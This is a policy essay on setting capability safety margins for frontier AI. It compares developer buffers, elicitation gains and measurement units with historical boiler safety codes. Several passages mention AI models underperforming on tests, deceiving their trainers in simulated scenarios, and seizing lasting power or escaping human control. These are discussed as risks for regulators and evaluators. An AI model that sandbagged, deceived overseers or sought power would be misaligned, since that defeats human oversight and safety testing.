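A safety factor can be expressed in effective compute, but it measures an increase in training rather than in danger. With six times the effective compute, a model might go from failing to succeeding at one hacking task while its results on another barely change. Anthropic also called measuring effective compute an open research question and expected that it might replace the unit.

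Developers mostly track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but later training can add a great deal of ability without changing the measure. This problem was central to a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to compare developers by their models' pretraining loss and to use it in shared safety standards. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text.

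The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scales are not comparable. He also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference arose after pretraining.

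If a law set a limit at a loss of 0.76, GPT-4o and o1 would both be 0.144 away from it, although o1 is clearly more capable. Kaplan expected that a cap on pretraining alone would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for high-scoring answers, and he thought this might be more dangerous. A METR staff member, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, was unsure that loss was the right measure but preferred it to raw compute, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

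Anthropic's index reflects the later training, but the ratio of two scores may not be a meaningful factor. Dividing 142.5 by 127 gives 1.12, which would mean that o1 is 12% more capable only if a score of zero meant no capability.

### Length of task

Testers can also measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, in minutes of a skilled person's time. Minutes have a true zero, and "a quarter of the threshold length" is easy to understand. Anthropic used a similar measure in 2025. To rule out two dangerous levels of ability in AI research, it accepted evidence that a model could not yet perform a wide range of software tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours. That range covers a factor of 4, so a model that can do the short tasks but not the long ones is hard to place.

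The measure also depends on the success rate that testers require, the kind of task and the resources they allow. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone raised the manageable task length by a factor of 6, which is more than a safety factor of 4 would have covered.

Uncertainty in the measurement can be almost as large. In November 2025 METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, with the upper end 4.2 times the central estimate. The interval accounts for the limited sample of tasks and attempts, but not for the possibility that somebody will find better tools.

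METR's test suite then contained about 170 tasks, only 14 of which took people eight hours or more. A strong model solves most of the short tasks, so the estimate for it depends heavily on those few long ones. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of at least eight hours, and the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed. Long tasks take a lot of work to add, because somebody has to write each one and skilled people usually have to spend a day or more on it to establish how long it takes.

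### Months of progress

A regulator could instead require a model to be several months of progress away from a threshold. Developers have used months when they had no better unit, because everyone agrees on how long a month is. Anthropic counted improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) in calendar months because it had no metric for their effect.

The amount of progress in a month can change, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, with a factor of 3 from more computing and a factor of 3 from better methods. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and a sixfold margin would take 4.9 months to cross instead of 9.8. A margin set at six months would vary in effective compute instead, from a factor of 3 at the slower rate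 to a factor of 9 at the faster one.

A margin in months therefore suits safeguards that take time to prepare. If a company needs six months to secure its computers against theft, it should start six months before its models reach the threshold, however fast they are improving. But the company has to forecast that date, and a forecast is less certain than a test result.

### Extra success for a human user

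The unit closest to actual harm is uplift, the extra success a model gives someone attempting something dangerous. Researchers can estimate it by having two groups of volunteers attempt the same harmless substitute task, one with the model's help and one without. If 20% succeed without the model and 40% with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

Zero uplift means that the model makes no difference compared with a baseline, which has to be specified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) compared models with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom in which each company excuses its own dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk.

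The choice of baseline can matter more than the margin. Suppose that 20% of people succeed at a task with a search engine, 35% with a rival's model and 40% with the new model. The new model's uplift is 20 points over the search engine but only 5 points over the rival, a fourfold difference. For its threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic now uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, so the baseline does not rise as rivals improve.

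Small trials also leave wide uncertainty. With 50 people in each group and success rates of 20% and 25%, the measured uplift is 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +21. A model measured at a quarter of a 20-point threshold could therefore be above it. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 1,500 people in each group.

### The factors of 6

Anthropic published its first margin in September 2023. It tested models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for the tests to raise an alarm while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern.

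The buffer was set at 6 because that exceeded the testing interval of 4. A model may pass a threshold between two tests, and a buffer larger than the interval lets training continue safely while testers work. Google's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, used the same reasoning. It aimed for tests every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were meant to give warning before a model came within 6 times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

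The two factors were identical but left different reserves. Suppose a model is just outside the buffer at one test, so it triggers no alarm, and the developer trains it until the next test is due.

| Developer | Growth between tests | Buffer | Distance left at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 6 times | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times |
| Google, 2024 | 6 times | 6 times | 6 ÷ 6 = 1, or nothing |

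Most of the buffer therefore allowed for the testing schedule. At best, Anthropic's model had a factor of 1.5 left for test errors and later improvements, and Google's had none. Both companies dealt with some of the elicitation gap separately from the buffer. Google counted any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and surrounding software as part of a model's ability. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it could become so through later training or tools that cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

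Anthropic then had to turn its buffer into a threshold on a test. For a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, it listed five example tasks that would each take an expert 2 to 8 hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic thought a 10% success rate would be easy to improve. The threshold was passing half the tasks, which Anthropic called conservative and chose to implement the buffer. To check that this threshold corresponded to a factor of 6, Anthropic would have needed to know how success on the tasks rises with effective compute.

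With five tasks, chance also has a large effect on the result. The next table is based on the assumptions that the tasks are equally hard, that the attempts are independent, and that half of the five tasks is rounded up to three.

| Model's success rate per attempt | Chance that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% |
| 1 in 5 | 99% |

Anthropic considered a model that succeeded on one attempt in ten easy to improve. Such a model would not trigger the alarm about a quarter of the time. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders and expected to change them.

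### What replaced the factors

In October 2024 Anthropic removed the factor of 6. According to the change log in its 2026 policy, the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" for confident predictions about the precise buffer. Methods written into the policy could also go out of date as research advanced. At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because its teams had been running frequent tests instead of developing better ones.

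The replacement resembled a performance-based code. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available enhancements improved surprisingly fast. Anthropic said the required margin allowed for customers fine-tuning the model, or thieves modifying it, in the months after the test, but admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. It asked its staff for informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests.

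The July 2026 version sets no numerical margin. It recommends that developers make a strong argument at each threshold that catastrophic harm is unlikely. One threshold, the automation of AI research, does include numbers. A model reaches it if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This factor of five defines the threshold, not a margin below it. Anthropic adds that an earlier, more easily measured threshold might be sensible, and concedes that this one has been hard to put into practice.

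Google kept the idea of a buffer in version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page. This version uses "alert thresholds" that should give warning if a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The rules for these thresholds do not specify how large the buffer must be. Google may test more often or move an alert threshold if progress speeds up. It may also move the threshold after a model has crossed it, if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. This avoids false alarms, but outsiders can't use a margin that moves to check whether the company kept its models far enough below the critical level.

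One of Google's exceptions shows that the margin a developer needs depends on how much harder outsiders might work than its own testers to draw out an ability. Criminals or governments may work harder than Google's testers at drawing out a model's hacking ability, so Google thinks those tests should be conservative. It does not expect outsiders to put much more effort than its own staff into using the model for AI research, so for that ability it may rely partly on how much its models are already speeding up its own work.

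The law does not set the size of the margin either. The EU code of practice requires an appropriate margin but gives no number, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks but do not set a margin below a threshold.

### How much ability can appear after training

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed published results and made the best early attempt to put elicitation gains on one scale. They sorted the methods into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and generating new training data. For each method, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a web browser raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a model without a browser needs five times the training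 compute to reach 50%, the browser's gain is a factor of 5.

Most of the methods were worth more than a factor of 5, and some more than 20. They were also cheap, since fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues warned that the enhancements would be hard to govern because many people could make them.

These gains could use up most or all of a factor of 6. A model exactly a factor of 6 below the threshold would still be a factor of 1.2 below it after an enhancement worth 5, but a factor of 3.3 above it after one worth 20. If the model started only a factor of 1.5 below, as Anthropic's schedule could allow, even the smaller enhancement would put it a factor of 3.3 above. Only enhancements that the testers had not already used would count, because the test score already includes the effect of the others.

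The review has clear limits as a basis for a legal number. It was not an experiment, and researchers are more likely to publish a method that works than one that fails, so its typical gain may be too high. On the other hand, it measured methods mostly one at a time. Two independent methods that each give a fivefold gain would together give a 25-fold gain, though in practice they may overlap. The review also predates models such as o1, which reason at length before they answer.

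Newer measurements agree that the gaps can be large, but they use different units:

| What changed | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench | 42% to 78% | 4.9 times the odds |
| Tools for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks | No improvement | None |
| 20 times as many tokens on AISI's hacking tasks | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 6 times the task length |
| Training after pretraining, GPT-4o compared with o1 | 127 to 142.5 on Anthropic's index | 15.5 points |

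These figures can't be averaged or compared directly with Davidson's factor of 5, because a sixfold increase in task length might take much more or much less than six times the compute. The last row also differs from the others because a major developer did the later training that separates o1 from GPT-4o, and an outsider with stolen weights might not be able to match it.

The newer evidence also comes from very few models. The CORE-Bench comparison covers a handful of models from one company on one test, and AISI's figures describe a single model. The two results for Opus 4.5 show that even a well-measured gap for one model on one test is weak evidence about the gap for another model or test. A margin based on the average gap would be too small for models with unusually large hidden gains, which are the ones that matter most.

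Ordinary further testing can also change a developer's view quickly. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after more evidence and tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. The threshold is defined in words. A model meets it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI could decide whether Astra fitted this description, but the description has no scale for marking a level four times lower.

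### Proposals for a margin without a size

Other writers have recommended margins without deriving a number. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise governments and companies to set thresholds with "adequate margins of safety" to allow for uncertainty in estimating and reducing risks. They do not specify in their list of recommendations how large an adequate margin would be, and they decline to give definitive estimates of likelihood. They note that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

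Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue of safety measures so that standards bodies could copy its text directly. They describe each measure but deliberately don't say when to use it. They argue that deciding how much risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement and should reflect what society as a whole finds acceptable, and they leave that decision outside the catalogue's scope. A standards committee that adopted their wording would still have to choose its own number for acceptable risk.

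In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A ratio between a machine's ability and a person's would need a scale with a true zero, just as a ratio between two models does. Task length could provide one for some kinds of work, but a model may complete a day's programming and fail at an hour's laboratory work.

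Raman and colleagues argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and for erring on the side of safety when data are scarce. For Opus 4.5, that could have meant treating the model as able to complete 20-hour tasks, the top of METR's original range, although the best estimate was under five hours.

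## Does the engineering precedent carry over to AI?

Writers on AI policy have already drawn opposite lessons from boiler law. A 2026 blog post, flyingpenguin's *No Brakes, No Speed*, argues that inspection makes a technology develop faster, since steam power grew after the boiler code arrived. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review article, counts the American steamboat acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 among laws that failed to prevent the harm they addressed. The case for a capability margin fixed by law needs more from this history than either lesson. Written out as numbered premises, it is:

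1. Codes fixed useful safety numbers before engineers understood why things failed.
2. They could do so because certain conditions held.
3. Those conditions hold well enough for AI.
4. The law can therefore fix an AI margin now and correct it later.

### Premise 1: useful numbers came before understanding

France set its fivefold proof test in 1823, while engineers still disagreed about why some boilers exploded. ASME set its factor of 5 in 1914, decades before anyone could calculate a boiler's chance of failure. Thomson says pressure vessels progressed largely empirically over many decades, as designers and operators learned from their own accidents and other people's.

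In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1992), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson compared boilers with software for programmers who were starting to put computers in charge of dangerous machinery. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021. Leveson accepts that engineers learn by trial and error. They study an accident, correct its cause, and eventually write the correction into a safety code. But she calls this a very slow way to gain knowledge.

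She also treats the early boilers as a warning. Engineers fitted safety valves and melting plugs, yet explosions became more common. They did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler, and they misjudged the people who ran it. Owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Twelve years later, Leveson wrote in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that accident rates fell rapidly only once engineers understood how steam forms, well after the middle of the century.

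Modern engineers work in that order too, according to the essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities.) The essay's author, a physicist whose colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the sun's outer atmosphere, says engineers first model how a device works and how its parts might fail, then use the model to determine how much margin the device needs.

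A narrower form of the premise can survive these objections. A safety factor can be useful before engineers know every cause of failure, provided they can measure the load and the strength that it compares. French engineers in the 1820s could not explain every boiler explosion, but they could measure the pressure, calculate the stress in the boiler wall, and break a sample of plate to find its strength. They did not know some of the ways the load could come to exceed the strength, but a thick wall helps against high pressure whatever caused it.

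The value of the early numbers is less certain. Leveson calls the steamboat act of 1852 the first successful regulatory law in the United States and credits it with reducing accidents, whereas Lindsey counts it as a failure. Both views are defensible, since accidents could have fallen overall even though the *Sultana* exploded in 1865 while the act was in force. The act also created a federal agency to enforce it, so even if it succeeded, we could not tell how much the pressure limit alone contributed.

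### Premise 2: the conditions behind the numbers

Five conditions helped safety factors to work. None held everywhere, and engineers often had to make up for a missing one.

| Condition | What it allowed | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and load share a unit | Dividing one by the other | Repeated flights weakened the Comet's cabin, so engineers also had to count flights |
| Makers can test samples to destruction | Measuring strength directly | Nobody can test all the soil under a building, so engineers measure how it behaves as they build |
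| Failures are frequent, visible and local | Correcting the rule after accidents | Walls in New Zealand rotted out of sight, and regulators reacted years late |
| The object does not gain power or change use after approval | Approving it once, then inspecting it for wear | Towns grew around gas pipelines, so operators have to keep counting the buildings |
| Failures are largely independent | Tolerating a few failures a year | Wartime ships shared the same brittle steel, so shipyards fitted straps to stop cracks |

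One objection is that codes have worked without some of these conditions, so perhaps none of them is necessary. Toxicologists, for instance, use a safety factor of 100 even though they can't give people harmful doses to find the limit.

But toxicologists do have a common unit and results from animal tests. Makers of nuclear reactor vessels have few failures to learn from, but they can break samples of the steel and calculate the stresses in detail. Each field used the conditions it had to make up for the one it lacked. New Zealand had nothing to make up for its slow feedback. A regulator could therefore manage without one or two of the conditions, but would have little to work with if most of them were missing.

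### Premise 3: do AI tests and AI harms share a unit?

A boiler's pressure and the pressure that would burst it are both measured in pounds per square inch. A model's ability and a capability threshold can also share a unit if testers express both as scores on the same test. But a test score does not measure harm to people, which is what regulators worry about.

Some researchers would therefore limit risk instead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a cap on how much an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They consider this more principled than a limit on what the model can do. For deliberate misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes connecting the two kinds of limit by starting from the expected harm, modeling how an AI system could add to it, and working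 back to a capability threshold.

This would give AI a common unit if researchers had the numbers. The paper proposes a minimum threshold for hacking but acknowledges important uncertainties in the quantities behind it. For biological weapons, it lacks expert estimates of how much a model would help at each stage of an attack. Errors in such estimates multiply across stages. If experts underestimated the model's effect on the chance of success by a factor of 2 at each of four stages, their estimate of the total effect would be too low by a factor of 16, more than three times the 1914 boiler factor.

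Even good estimates would apply only to particular uses. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the safety of critical systems such as flight controls, point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that hazards lie in a system's surroundings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but does not certify software separately. Developers of general-purpose models don't know most of the products that will use their models. Khlaaf and West go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), rejecting tests of general ability as evidence that any particular system is safe.

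The harm an AI model does depends much more on who uses it and for what than the harm a boiler does, so two models with the same score may need very different limits. Boiler inspectors did not need to know whether a boiler would power a sawmill or a shoe factory, because the main danger in both places was pressure, which a valve could limit.

### Testing to destruction

In some ways AI is easier to test than steel. Copies of a model are identical, so testers need not worry that they have picked an unusually strong one. They can run thousands of attempts without using up any material, and they can remove a model's safeguards to see what it does without them.

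However, unlike steel, a model may perform below its ability in a test. Testers therefore need a way to tell whether a low score reflects low ability, and more tests of the same kind do not provide one. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers do not understand in detail how these models work, so they have to test them as black boxes. They think this gives very low confidence, and that the field needs theories that connect test results with how a system will behave in use.

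Aviation shows that testing can prove little without such theories. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of high-risk industries by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the FAA wants critical systems to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to demonstrate that with 95% confidence by testing alone. Aircraft makers instead combine tests with reviews and analysis of designs that they understand.

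The physicist's main worry is that tests and real use will differ. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still crash in cold rain. With AGI, the most dangerous situation would be a real opportunity for AI systems to seize lasting power, and nobody can stage that safely. Testing weaker systems first may not help either. If people feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they could not rule that out by exploding one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful.

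Engineers have sometimes succeeded without a full test. The physicist's colleagues built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe that they could test only against separate hazards, such as heat and radiation, and it worked on its first trip into the sun's outer atmosphere. This is good evidence against the view that destructive tests are indispensable, but it gives premise 3 little support. The engineers could do without a full test because they understood the device, and nobody yet understands AI models that well.

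One reader of the essay suggested a more modest goal, such as 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks. The physicist thought this was better than nothing but inadequate for systems that will work in unfamiliar conditions. At that reliability, a model used a billion times a day would fail 100,000 times a day, which might be acceptable if the failures were spelling mistakes but not if the model were helping people with weapons.

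### Failures that teach

Engineers could learn from boiler explosions because they were frequent and obvious. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2025, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer explains why visibility matters. A flat tyre on a moving car is an evident failure because the driver soon notices it, while a flat spare is a hidden failure that the driver may discover only when the spare is needed. In a refinery, a valve can be stuck open unnoticed for months until someone urgently needs to close it.

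AI models also fail visibly and often, which is the best argument that this condition holds. Developers even provoke failures by putting a model in a simulated situation where it has an incentive to deceive its trainers, to see whether it does. But the engineer warns against then training the model to pass such tests, because the training may also reward it for deceiving people more skilfully, which would hide the failure. Boiler makers did not have this problem, because repairing one leak did not make other leaks harder to find.

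A country can recover from a dam failure and change its rules, but it might not get that chance after a disaster with an advanced AI system. By 2004 Leveson thought losses from accidents in general had grown so large that engineers needed to put more effort into preventing the first accident. But governments have often waited for an accident before making rules. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976.

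Regulators could try to learn from near misses instead. Suppose there is one disaster for every 100 near misses, and developers report 20 near misses a year. On average, there would be five years to find the common cause before the first disaster. The method fails if the disaster has a different cause from the near misses, or if nobody acts on the reports.

The year before the disaster of December 1984, the chemical plant at Bhopal in India had a similar leak without the same catastrophic result. Leveson describes how its owners, under pressure to save money, had stopped refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. Many small decisions together removed the plant's safety margin, and the earlier leak did not prompt the owners to restore it.

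### A boiler whose pressure keeps rising

Imagine a boiler with no safety valve that works at 100 psi and would burst at 500, so its safety factor is 5. After an inspector approves it, its users find better ways to fire it, and the pressure rises by the same percentage every year while the strength of the metal stays the same. The table shows how long the boiler would last with this factor and with two larger ones.

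| Yearly rise in pressure | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.1 years | 8.8 years | 11.4 years |
| 60% | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 100% | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |

A larger safety factor only delays the explosion if the pressure in a vessel keeps rising. When the pressure doubles every year, doubling the factor delays the explosion by one year, however large the factor already is. An inspector who doesn't know how fast the pressure will rise cannot say how long the approval should last.

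An AI model resembles this boiler when people find better prompts and tools for it after release. Real gains are less regular than 30% a year, and for some models and tests they are zero. Rust also reduces a real boiler's reserve, but inspectors can measure the remaining metal and estimate how quickly it is thinning.

The capability threshold, which corresponds to the boiler's strength, might also change. Shah and colleagues expect developers to revise thresholds as society adapts to AI. For example, if companies learned to repair security flaws more quickly, a given level of hacking ability would do less damage, so the threshold could be higher.

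An obvious remedy is to inspect the boiler every year. If pressure rises by 30% a year, a safety factor of 5 would fall to about 3.8 by the next visit, which leaves plenty of time to act. Other industries already check products after approval. Behrens and Özcan report that American and British nuclear operators must renew their licences regularly, and drug makers must keep submitting safety data once a medicine is on sale.

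Retesting an AI model works only if the testers know the latest ways to improve its performance, because a test with old tools may miss recent gains. Someone must also be able to act on the result, as a boiler's operator can by lowering the pressure. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, but once a developer has published the weights, it can't take them back. Raman and colleagues therefore want an especially cautious limit for such models, and suggest setting one about halfway to the ability of a human expert. The initial margin for a published model would have to cover every later improvement, because the developer couldn't withdraw the model if a retest showed it had become dangerous.

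### Failures that come together

Suppose 10,000 boilers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a given year. About ten will explode each year, and insurers can plan for that. Now suppose 10,000 copies of an AI model share one flaw, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing failures in a given year. The average is still ten failures a year, but almost every year will have none, and in a bad year all 10,000 copies could fail. Regulators would learn much less about the model than about the boilers from a long period without failures.

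Shared flaws also weaken backup systems. Suppose each of two safeguards misses 1 dangerous request in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. If shared flaws cause the second to miss half of the requests that get past the first, both will miss 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many.

Leveson found that aircraft software engineers had mistakenly borrowed a safety method from electronic hardware, where identical parts wear out at different times. They had several teams write the same program, ran all the versions and took the majority answer. But programs do not wear out, and separate teams can make the same design error. Experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions failed independently. Bloomfield and Rushby still think that differently designed backups usually improve safety, but say the size of the improvement is very hard to show.

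Another reader of the high-reliability essay was more hopeful about large numbers of copies, suggesting that if 99.9% of them behaved well, they could help catch the rest, much as reliable institutions can be made up of unreliable people. This could work if bad behaviour were scattered among the copies, but not if they all had the same fault. One advantage of identical copies over boilers is that a developer that still controls them can correct them all at once.

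### Premise 4: fix a number now and correct it later

Each condition is weaker for AI than it was for boilers, but a regulator could still choose a large margin now and reduce it as knowledge improves. ASME similarly began with a factor of 5 and later accepted 3.5. Raman and colleagues would let their cautious thresholds change after rigorous assessment. They also suggest comparing a threshold with the top of the uncertainty range around a measurement, not only with the average. Developers with imprecise measurements would then face a stricter limit and have a reason to run larger trials.

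Corrections to AI rules would have to come faster, though. ASME kept its main pressure-vessel factor at 4 from 1951 to 1999, but an AI rule could go out of date in a year or two. Lindsey examines California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Analysts projected that the cost of training on that scale would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would have dropped below $100 million in 2025, and the law would have stopped covering new models of that size even if they were no safer.

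From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the bill's limit on calculations, but not lower its limit on cost. Better drafting could have avoided this restriction. An expert committee could revise the numbers without a new law, as ASME's committees do. Lindsey concludes that AI law needs technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. But a committee can also revise numbers for bad reasons, and Leveson warns that manufacturers sometimes dominate the writing of standards and weaken them. An early draft of SB 1047 covered cheaper models that performed as well as the largest ones, but legislators removed that clause under political pressure.

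Starting with a large safety factor also has a drawback. A boiler with unnecessarily thick walls is expensive but still makes steam, whereas an excessive AI margin could keep a useful and harmless model off the market. Leveson gives a precedent from the 1890s, when British rules required more electrical insulation than necessary. Critics blamed the rules for the slow spread of electricity in Britain. Many British engineers replied that the rules also reduced fires and injuries, and that accidents were common in the less regulated United States. The dispute weakens flyingpenguin's claim that inspection speeds up a technology, since the effect depends on what the inspectors require.

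The hardest objection to answer is that the first mistake with AI may be impossible to correct. An engineer writing for MIRI estimates that the oil and gas industry routinely accepts about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a single hazard will kill somebody. When the danger is much greater, mature industries do not start an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided that he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million.

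The engineer uses 5 to 10%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, as the risk of human extinction from AI. The engineer roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would reduce this risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge research effort would reduce it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, that would leave a risk of 50 to 500 in a million, still far above Compton's limit. The starting figure comes from a survey of opinion, not a measured failure rate, but the conclusion would hold unless that figure were much too high.

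This objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices, and whether people could recover from it. If a margin for hacking ability proved too small, a series of damaging but survivable attacks might follow, and regulators could raise the margin. If the danger were a permanent loss of control over AI, regulators could not count on a second attempt. Premise 4 is therefore reasonable for recoverable harms, provided that regulators can act quickly, but the history of boilers gives it little support for irreversible ones.

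### Where the writers part

The writers disagree about which dangers matter most. The MIRI engineer and the physicist worry mainly about AI that could overpower humanity. Bloomfield and Rushby think safety commitments focus too narrowly on extreme misuse, and want more attention to ordinary harms such as unemployment and unreliable information. Khlaaf and West call the existential risks speculative. They accuse AI companies of using such fears, along with talk of an arms race with China, to weaken safety standards for military systems.

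Khlaaf and West nevertheless agree with Behrens and Özcan that public institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable and that developers should have to show they meet the limit. Behrens and Özcan find this arrangement in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and note that AI companies were setting their own limits. Khlaaf and West take a similar principle from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks but leave the decision to others. The two pairs disagree about the companies' role in defining the danger. Behrens and Özcan would use the companies' lists of severe risks as a starting point for international agreement, whereas Khlaaf and West think the companies already have too much influence.

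Experts also disagree about what developers should have to show. Khlaaf and West want numerical targets for specific systems. The strictest level of one existing scheme requires a safety function to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Bloomfield and Rushby add a full analysis of the system's surroundings and a separate, simpler "guard" that checks what the AI does. The physicist doubts that anyone could write an exact specification for AGI, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had foreseen. Similarly, Jeff Bezos could not have specified Amazon's cloud-computing business in 1994. The physicist still thinks engineers must somehow reach the same depth of understanding before they release such a system.

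Leveson preferred safer designs to holding a technology back. James Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam and Thomas Edison against high-voltage electricity, but both achieved little more than delay. She thought it was more practical to develop safety devices for high-voltage systems, as the inventor Elihu Thomson did. For software, she praised a Canadian nuclear shutdown program of about 6,000 lines, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and criticised an English one of 100,000 lines. The engineer writing for MIRI, by contrast, wants superintelligence delayed until people know how to build it safely, and mostly doubts that any safeguard could contain it if it were hostile.

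## What an AI margin rule would require under each type of code

A legislature that still wanted a capability margin could write it as a fixed number, a calibrated factor or a required result. The table shows what each would involve.

| Type of rule | What the regulator needs | What the developer shows | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | A named test, a named level of elicitation and a divisor | A score below the limit | The test goes out of date |
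| Calibrated factor | Records of how much past models gained after testing, and an acceptable chance of error | A score below a limit calculated from those records | New models gain more than old ones did |
| Required result | A stated level of safety, and reviewers who can judge an argument | A safety case | Reviewers accept a weak argument |

Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours. This threshold and the factors applied to it below are hypothetical. Task length has a true zero, so a regulator can sensibly divide it by a safety factor.

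### A fixed number needs a fixed test

A factor of 10 would limit models to tasks of 48 minutes. This limit is less precise than it sounds, because whether a model meets it can depend on the token budget used in testing. The model in AISI's hacking tests managed 40-minute tasks with 2.5 million tokens, which is within the limit, but 4-hour tasks with 50 million, which is well over it.

Safety factors for steel depend on the test in the same way. A steel bar breaks at a higher stress if the machine pulls it quickly, and at a much lower stress if it is red-hot. Testing standards therefore fix the shape of the bar, the speed of the pull and the temperature. If a new test made every bar look 20% stronger, ASME's factor of 3.5 would effectively fall to about 2.9 with no change to the code. An AI rule would have to specify the version of the test, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts,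 the required success rate and any retraining.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* comes close to this for hacking. It uses TLO, a simulated company network that a model must attack in 32 steps, with a budget of 100 million tokens. Testers must decide beforehand what surrounding software the model will use and how many attempts it will get. A model reaches the lowest proposed threshold when its rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero.

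| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
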